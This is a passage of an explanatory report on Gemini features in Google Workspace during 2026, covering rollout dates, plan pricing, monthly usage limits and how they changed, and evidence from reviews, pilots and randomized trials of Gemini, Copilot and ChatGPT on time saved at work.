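Google's *Expanded language support for building and editing spreadsheets with Gemini* (2026) describes the June update for Sheets, which added languages such as Thai, Hungarian and Catalan. This suggests that Google was no longer limiting the Sheets features to the United States by then. The Drive features had also started in the United States, and in June Google was still referring users to a list of supported locations for Ask Gemini.

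Ask Gemini supports the same 29 languages on phones as on the web, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Drive now available on mobile* (2026). Sood's *Google Sheets on iPhone finally catches up to Android* (2026) reports that the Sheets app got Gemini on Android in September and on iPhones in October.

Many employees got the features later than these dates suggest. Workspace administrators choose between Rapid Release, which delivers new features as soon as they are ready, and Scheduled Release, which gives their organization more time to prepare. For Ask Gemini in English, Rapid Release began on April 22 and Scheduled Release on May 6, according to Devicebase, which reposts Google's announcements. Each rollout could take up to 15 days, so some employees may have waited until about May 21. For the other 28 languages, they could have waited until about June 10.

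### What the plans cost

In early 2025 Google stopped selling Gemini to businesses as an add-on, included it in the plans themselves and raised their prices. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, puts the increase at $2 to $4 per user, or 16% to 22% of the list price. Those figures fit a rise from about $12 to $14 a month for a cheaper plan and from about $18 to $22 for a more expensive one. They describe the 2025 change, and current prices may differ.

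Whether this was a good deal depends on how many employees use Gemini. Suppose a company's price rose by $2 a month for each of its 50 employees, or $100 a month. That works out to $2 for each person who uses Gemini if everyone does, but $20 if only five do. A company that had already been buying the add-on for everyone could save money, while one that didn't want Gemini had to pay more anyway. Redress Compliance argues that companies could only accept the new price at renewal or leave.

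For schools, Google lists AI Pro for Education at $24 per user per month on a flexible plan, or $20 with an annual commitment. Resellers may offer discounts.

Businesses that need higher limits can buy AI Expanded Access, which Google (2026) introduced on February 5. Administrators assign it to particular employees, so a company doesn't have to buy it for everyone. They can see how much each employee uses each AI feature, which helps them decide who needs it. Google said at the time that most business plans would continue to include standard access to its advanced AI features at no extra cost.

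### Current limits for businesses

Google's *About AI usage limits* gives these monthly limits for each person:

| Feature | Business and Enterprise Standard and Plus | AI Expanded Access |
|---|---|---|
| Matching tools in Docs | 30 uses | 150 uses |
| Building and editing spreadsheets | 100 prompts | 500 prompts |
| AI function in Sheets | 5,000 cells | 25,000 cells |
| Creating a Sheets canvas | 60 | 300 |
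| Images from Google's best image model, in Slides and Vids | 30 | 300 |

Vids is Google's video editor. The table doesn't cover ordinary drafting with "Help me create". Google said in February that this drafting came with "generous limits" for everyday needs, but gave no number.

The limit on full presentations is unclear. In early December, Google still listed them as having "promotional access until December 1, 2026" and gave no figure for the limit that would follow. Promotional access means Google allows more use than it plans to allow later. At the feature's launch in June, Google said this period would last until at least August 1. It later moved the date to September 1 and then to December 1. Google may have extended the period again or begun enforcing a limit. Users see a notification during promotional access, so the marketing manager at the clothing company can look for one the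 next time she makes a presentation.

### What the limits allow in practice

A limit of 5,000 cells is enough for fifty fills of 100 cells each, but large tables use it up quickly. The marketing manager has 500 customer messages and wants a label and a reply for each, which makes 1,000 cells. If she gets a new list of that size every week, four lists use 4,000 cells. She can then redo one of them before she reaches the limit and has to wait until the next month.

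Since October, one request has been able to fill up to 3,000 cells, or 60% of the monthly allowance. If the prompt for a request that size is wrong, the remaining 2,000 cells aren't enough to rerun it on the whole table. Trying the prompt on 20 rows first saves both quota and time spent checking results. Refreshing old results presumably uses quota too, because Google counts every cell that the AI function generates.

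The monthly limit of 100 building prompts works out to about five per working day. Ruth, who runs the appliance repair company, might need one prompt to build her dashboard and six more to correct it. At that rate, she could make 14 dashboards a month. That is more than most small businesses need, but an analyst who builds spreadsheets all day could run out.

The matching tools in Docs have the lowest limit of the three, at between one and two uses per working day. A prompt that asks Gemini to match both the format and the writing style counts as one use, so it makes sense to request them together.

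### How Google counts

A prompt counts toward the usage limit if it successfully produces a response, even a poor one. Follow-ups count too, including "try again". Someone who gets a poor spreadsheet and asks for three corrections has used four prompts. Writing a detailed first request and fixing small mistakes by hand can therefore make the allowance last longer.

Simple questions in Sheets, such as how a formula works or where to find a value, don't count toward the usage limit. Requests that build a sheet, analyze its data or take several steps typically do. It's not certain whether borderline requests count, such as asking Gemini to review every formula on a tab.

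In Slides, the image limit applies when someone generates an image or turns a whole slide into one, but not when Gemini makes an editable slide. People who reach the limit can still generate images with an older model, though it may not be able to make infographics.

The monthly limits reset at midnight Pacific time on the first of the month, which is 8 a.m. in London in winter. Unused allowance doesn't carry over, and employees can't share it. But if the manager runs out of cells halfway down a table, a colleague who can edit the spreadsheet could presumably fill the rest using their own allowance. Google usually warns people as they approach a limit.

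### How the limits changed during 2026

For the first months after the launch, business customers had promotional access to the Docs and Sheets features. Google planned to start enforcing limits on July 15, and then raised two of them:

| Monthly limit on standard plans | Planned for July 15 | By mid-August | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tools in Docs | 5 uses | 5 uses | 30 uses |
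| Building and editing spreadsheets | 60 prompts | 100 prompts | 100 prompts |
| AI function in Sheets | 5,000 cells | 5,000 cells | 5,000 cells |

Google raised the AI Expanded Access limits for the same features in proportion, so they are still five times the standard ones.

Five uses a month was very little for the matching tools. An office that got used to restyling a report every day in June, for example, would have used up its new allowance in the first week after July 15. Promotional access lets people try a feature thoroughly, but it can also mislead a company about what its plan includes. A company that measures a feature's benefits during such a period should check whether the later limit allows the same amount of use.

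The AI Expanded Access add-on was originally the middle option, below the more expensive AI Ultra Access, which Google began withdrawing on July 7. According to Google's *AI Ultra Access*, businesses on flexible plans moved automatically to AI Expanded Access that day, and those on annual plans move at their next renewal. Google cancels the add-on for schools without replacing it.

The change mostly affected programmers and people who make videos. AI Ultra Access had included the coding tools Antigravity, Gemini CLI and Gemini Code Assist, as well as the video tool Flow. AI Expanded Access doesn't include the coding tools, and it lost Flow on the same day. Google directs businesses that want to keep the coding tools to separate products, including Gemini Enterprise, which costs $30 or $50 depending on the edition, according to Redress Compliance. Google didn't withdraw Google AI Ultra, a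 separate product with a similar name for personal accounts.

### Computing-based limits in the Gemini app

In Docs and Sheets, Google limits Gemini use by the number of prompts or cells. In May, it switched the separate Gemini app to limits based on how much computing each request needs. According to Quartz (2026), this depends on the complexity of the request, the tools Gemini uses and the length of the conversation. A question about a 300-page report therefore uses more of the allowance than a spelling question. Under the old system, each would have counted as one prompt.

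This matches Google's costs more closely but makes the limit harder to predict. A person can count 100 prompts, but can't easily tell how much computing a question about a long file will need. Subscribers soon complained that a handful of prompts had used up their allowance.

Google loosened its usage limits about a week after announcing them. It capped how much of the allowance a single prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro could use, and stopped counting prompts to Flash-Lite, a smaller model. heise's *Google loosens usage limits for Gemini models after user feedback* reports that Josh Woodward, who leads the Gemini app, also said failed requests wouldn't count. Google planned to show people in more detail what was using up their allowance, and to sell extra credits to those who ran out.

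Gemini Notebook switched to compute-based usage limits in September, as the Gemini app had already done, according to Li (2026) in *Gemini Notebook switching to compute-based usage limits, like Gemini app*. Google still lists some Gemini app limits for business accounts as numbers of prompts, such as up to 300 a day for the Thinking option on standard plans.

In December, AI Ultra subscribers complained again. *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reports that one user compared their usage before and after December 1 and calculated that the weekly allowance on the larger of two Ultra plans had dropped about 40%, from about 2,200 units to nearly 1,300. This is one person's measurement, and many of the complaints came from people who use Gemini for programming, so it is weak evidence about limits in Docs or Sheets. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* reports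 that Google had also removed some of its more efficient models. Subscribers who switched to a more demanding model would use up their allowance faster even if its size had stayed the same.

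## Whether the features save time and produce usable work

By early December 2026, no independent controlled study had compared how quickly and how well people work with and without the March features. Google's own study covers only one feature, Fill with Gemini, and reports only speed. The other direct evidence comes from short reviews and from trials of older versions of Gemini, so the best evidence on time saved is about similar assistants, especially Microsoft 365 Copilot.

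### Hands-on reviews

Amanda Caswell tried two of the features in *Google Drive just got AI Overviews*, an article for Tom's Guide. In Sheets, she asked for a week's editorial calendar for social media, and Gemini produced a structured spreadsheet. In Slides, she added her project launch notes and the calendar to the side panel, and Gemini made slides that matched her existing theme.

Caswell mentions no mistakes or repairs and doesn't say how long either task took. The calendar was an easy test because ideas for posts can't be factually wrong. The slides were a harder test because Gemini could have copied details such as a launch date incorrectly from the notes, but she doesn't describe checking them. She calls the result an entire presentation, but Google said at the time that Gemini could add only one slide at a time, so she may have built it in steps. Despite its headline, the article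 doesn't report a test of "Help me create" in Docs and only explains how the feature works.

Android Authority's test of the comment tools in Docs and Graham Barlow's attempt to redesign an art lesson are just as small. To decide whether Gemini is worth using for a monthly report, the marketing manager at the clothing company would need to know how long the draft takes, how long she would spend fixing it, and how long the report takes by hand. None of these reviewers gives those times.

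### Trials of Gemini at work

In October 2024, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, gave about 250 employees access to Gemini for 90 days. Halfway through, it interviewed 10 of the 13 most frequent users, according to GSA's *Learning about employees’ experience and support needs while using AI*. These users found that Gemini worked best on small, concrete tasks, such as help with coding.

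Interviews with the most enthusiastic users can't show how much time a typical employee saved. Even these users mostly used Gemini's web app rather than Gemini inside Workspace. Their preference for small tasks may be out of date because the models have improved a lot since 2024, although a small result is still easier to check than a whole spreadsheet.

In a six-month pilot in Northern Ireland, 100 teachers used Gemini and Workspace and estimated that they saved around ten hours a week, according to Digital Watch's *Northern Ireland teachers reclaim hours with AI*. They recorded more than 600 uses, including risk assessments, mind maps and Irish language lessons. Google supplied the technology and promoted the pilot in *How AI is giving Northern Ireland teachers time back*.

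A trial of ChatGPT with a comparison group found a far smaller saving. In the Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, teachers who used ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing lessons and resources, which was 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the 81.5 minutes spent by teachers who agreed to avoid such tools. An expert panel reviewed the lesson resources without knowing which teachers had used ChatGPT, and the quality didn't appear to suffer.

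The Northern Ireland estimate is about 24 times as large. Both figures could be right, because the Northern Ireland teachers used Gemini for many kinds of work. But eliminating all the preparation in the ChatGPT trial would have saved less than an hour and a half a week. To save ten hours, teachers would also need large savings on a lot of other work.

Companies' own results are harder to assess. On a page for potential customers, Google quotes JK Krug, a vice president at the credit bureau Equifax, who says that 90% of trial users saw the quality and quantity of their work increase. He also says that almost every business unit saved over an hour per day, presumably per person, since an hour shared by a whole department would be trivial. The page doesn't include that detail or how Equifax measured time or quality.

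Google also paid for Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact Of Google Workspace With Gemini* (2026), a study of costs and benefits. Forrester published it in February, before the new features came out.

### The randomized trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest study of an office assistant, an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft and one at Harvard Business School. Microsoft also recruited the companies and had a commercial interest in the outcome.

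Each company put forward a group of workers, and a randomly chosen subset got Copilot for six months. Random selection matters because people who choose to use an assistant may already differ from those who don't. The researchers used records from Microsoft's software, such as when a person opened an email or edited a document, rather than workers' recollections. They couldn't see the content, so the study doesn't measure the quality of the work.

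| Measure | Average before the trial | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Estimated change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, per week | 11.65 hours | −1.29 hours | −3.56 hours |
| Longer stretches without email, per week | 26.18 hours | +1.44 hours | +3.96 hours |
| Teams meetings, per week | 5.22 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Working in Word, per week | 1.63 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
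| From starting a document to completing it | 186.5 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| The same, for documents with several authors | 287.9 hours | −41.6 hours | −72.8 hours |

Regular users are people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. The researchers couldn't simply compare them with everyone else, because people with overflowing inboxes might be more likely to use Copilot. In effect, they divided the change for everyone offered Copilot by the increase in the share of regular users that the offer caused. The email figures imply an increase of about 36 percentage points:

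1.29 / 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

The estimate for regular users assumes that occasional users save nothing, so it is too high if they do save some time. For a company deciding whether to pay for everyone, the 1.29 hours is the more useful figure because it includes people who ignored the tool.

The email result also depends on how the researchers measured time spent on email. They counted a session as continuing until 15 minutes passed without the person opening another email. If the marketing manager opens six emails over an hour, one every ten minutes, while she works on a campaign plan, nearly the whole hour counts as email time. If she reads the same six emails together, only a few minutes count.

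Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, so some of the 3.56 hours may reflect better grouping rather than less reading. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a first analysis of the experiment, estimated that users spent about 31 fewer minutes a week reading email. Fewer interruptions are also valuable, but they don't mean that users had three and a half hours less work.

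The evidence on documents weakened between the two analyses. In January 2025, the researchers reported that Copilot users completed Word documents 12% faster, which saved almost a day. In May, with more companies, they estimated a saving of 9.8 hours, or about 5%. They also changed how they calculated uncertainty, because workers at the same company tend to change together. The new margin of error was about 28 hours, so the true effect could be anything from a 20% speedup to a slowdown of almost 10%.

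These hours include nights and weekends. A report started on Monday and finished on Thursday counts as three days, even if the writing took two hours. Time spent in Word didn't clearly change, so the experiment doesn't show that Copilot reduced the work of writing.

Documents with several authors are the exception. Regular users completed them about three days (25%) sooner, though the margin of error is wide here too. The researchers suggest that people may feel more comfortable using AI to keep up with colleagues' edits than to draft text. If so, the comment summaries that Google added to Docs in July could be more useful than Google's modest description suggests.

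### What British civil servants reported

The UK Government gave Copilot to 20,000 employees from September 30 to December 31, 2024. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day and that 82% didn't want to go back to working without it. But the time savings come from a survey, and Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* describes the research as a "user perception study".

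The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, gave out 1,000 Copilot licenses for three months and examined what people used the tool for, whether it saved them time and how satisfied they were (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that most users saved some time, with the largest savings on written work, but that some other tasks took longer with Copilot than without it. The department found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity.

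People can save time without getting more done. An official who finishes a briefing 20 minutes sooner might use the time to check it more carefully, or to write another, unnecessary document. The finding also doesn't prove that productivity stayed the same, since a small improvement in a government department is hard to detect in three months.

Converting the main results to weekly figures shows how much they differ:

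| Trial | Tool | Time saved per person per week | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland teachers | Gemini | About 10 hours | Teachers' estimates |
| Equifax | Gemini | Over 5 hours, if the daily hour is per person | Company statement |
| UK Government | Copilot | 2 hours 10 minutes | Survey |
| Dillon and colleagues | Copilot | 1 hour 17 minutes, on email | Software records, randomized groups |
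| Education Endowment Foundation | ChatGPT | 25 minutes, on lesson preparation | Comparison group |

The trials with comparison groups found the smallest savings, partly because each of the two figures covers only one kind of work. Another reason is that people who report their own savings have to guess how long the task would have taken without the tool. They probably remember a draft that appeared in a minute more easily than corrections spread over an afternoon, so I expect most self-reported savings to be too high.

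VentureBeat wrote at the March launch that early studies, which it didn't name, suggest productivity gains of 15% to 35%, and that companies could maintain their output with smaller teams. The Copilot experiment is a poor basis for cutting staff, because the researchers found no clear increase in the number of documents people completed. They also cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found widespread use of AI chatbots at work had no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

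### Which results could apply to Gemini

Copilot and Gemini do similar things, and the Copilot finding most likely to apply to Gemini is that people quickly change how they do the work they control themselves. Anyone can start using Ask Gemini to look for an old contract, but a team has to agree before it shortens its meetings or relies on a shared project in Drive.

Use of Gemini will probably be uneven too, as it was with Copilot. More than 90% of the workers offered Copilot tried it, but in the last two months of the study only about 37% used it in a typical week. The average worker used it in 6% of weeks at one company and 75% at another. A worker's company predicted use better than their industry or earlier work habits did. Training and management may explain this, though the researchers couldn't measure either.

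We can infer much less about Gemini in 2026 from the size of the effect on documents. At the time, Copilot in Word could draft text and answer questions about a document, whereas Gemini's "Help me create" can gather sources and produce a formatted file. Today's models are also much more capable. The savings could therefore be larger now, but people also have more generated work to check.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about Sheets and Slides. The researchers didn't estimate how much time Copilot saved in Excel or PowerPoint, where workers used it less than in Word. Ruth can't learn from this study whether Gemini would build her profit dashboard faster than she could.

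Laboratory studies don't settle the question either. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that controlled experiments isolate an effect well but often lack realism. In a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, which Dillon and colleagues discuss, people using ChatGPT finished professional writing tasks faster and produced better work. The effect on speed was far larger than in the Copilot trial. Participants in such experiments get one task that suits the tool, while employees have to work out which parts of their job it suits.

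### Drafting time, checking time and other people's time

The evidence that these tools save time is strongest for finding information and writing first drafts. People with Copilot read about nine fewer emails a week but replied to almost as many conversations, so they don't seem to have neglected their inboxes. The evidence on drafts comes from the teachers who used ChatGPT and the British officials, who saved the most time on written work. None of these trials measured routine formatting separately, but the tools could plausibly save time there too, because a person can quickly check whether the headings match.

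Correcting and verifying the output can use up the time saved. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of how people rate Copilot, cites earlier research that found this, especially on complex, specialized or creative tasks. In the study itself, ratings of output quality changed much less over time than ratings of benefits such as faster work. The paper attributes this difference to people having learned where Copilot helps. A new user's first week with Gemini may therefore be a poor guide to its value.

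Another worry is that people save time by sending colleagues longer and weaker documents. In the January analysis, workers offered Copilot started 4.6% more Word documents and read 6% more of their colleagues' unfinished ones. The May analysis found no clear increase in completed documents overall. But the researchers didn't measure length, quality or the time readers spent, and few people were using Copilot in Word. The blind review of lesson resources is better evidence on quality, though its results may not apply to business documents such as a report to directors.

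Suppose Gemini saves the marketing manager 60 minutes on a report, and she spends 20 minutes checking it. She gains 40 minutes. If the report is two pages longer than the one she would have written, and each of its ten readers needs five more minutes, they lose 50 minutes between them. The company is 10 minutes worse off:

60 − 20 − (10 × 5) = −10

A writer could truthfully say in a survey that Gemini saved her 40 minutes on a report. But if ten people each spend four extra minutes reading it, they cancel her gain, so it's worth using some of the saved time to shorten the draft.

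The company could run its own test by tossing a coin for each of its next 20 routine reports to decide whether the author uses Gemini. It could record the time spent on writing, checking and reading each report, and have someone grade the reports without knowing which authors used Gemini. Twenty reports would reveal only a large difference, but the result would apply to the company's own work and the current version of Gemini.

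### Unwanted prompts and buttons

Some of the irritation with Gemini comes from having to see it at all. On launch day, Ars Technica's *Gemini burrows deeper into Google Workspace with revamped document creation and editing* (2026) pointed out that every new Google Doc already had various AI tools at the top of the page, and joked that people would soon never have to use their "squishy human brain" again. Google has since added the bottom bar and the unprompted draft replies to comments.

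Ignoring a Gemini button takes only a second or two, but the distraction may bother people more than the lost time, especially those who open a blank page to think. The buttons help others discover features they would otherwise miss. But a well-timed offer of help can also lead someone to use Gemini for a two-line reply they could have written faster themselves.

Turning off smart features also removes the parts of Gemini a person likes, and an administrator's switch for Docs affects that person's colleagues too. Someone who wants Ask Gemini in Drive but Docs without Gemini's prompts may therefore have to put up with the Gemini buttons in Docs.
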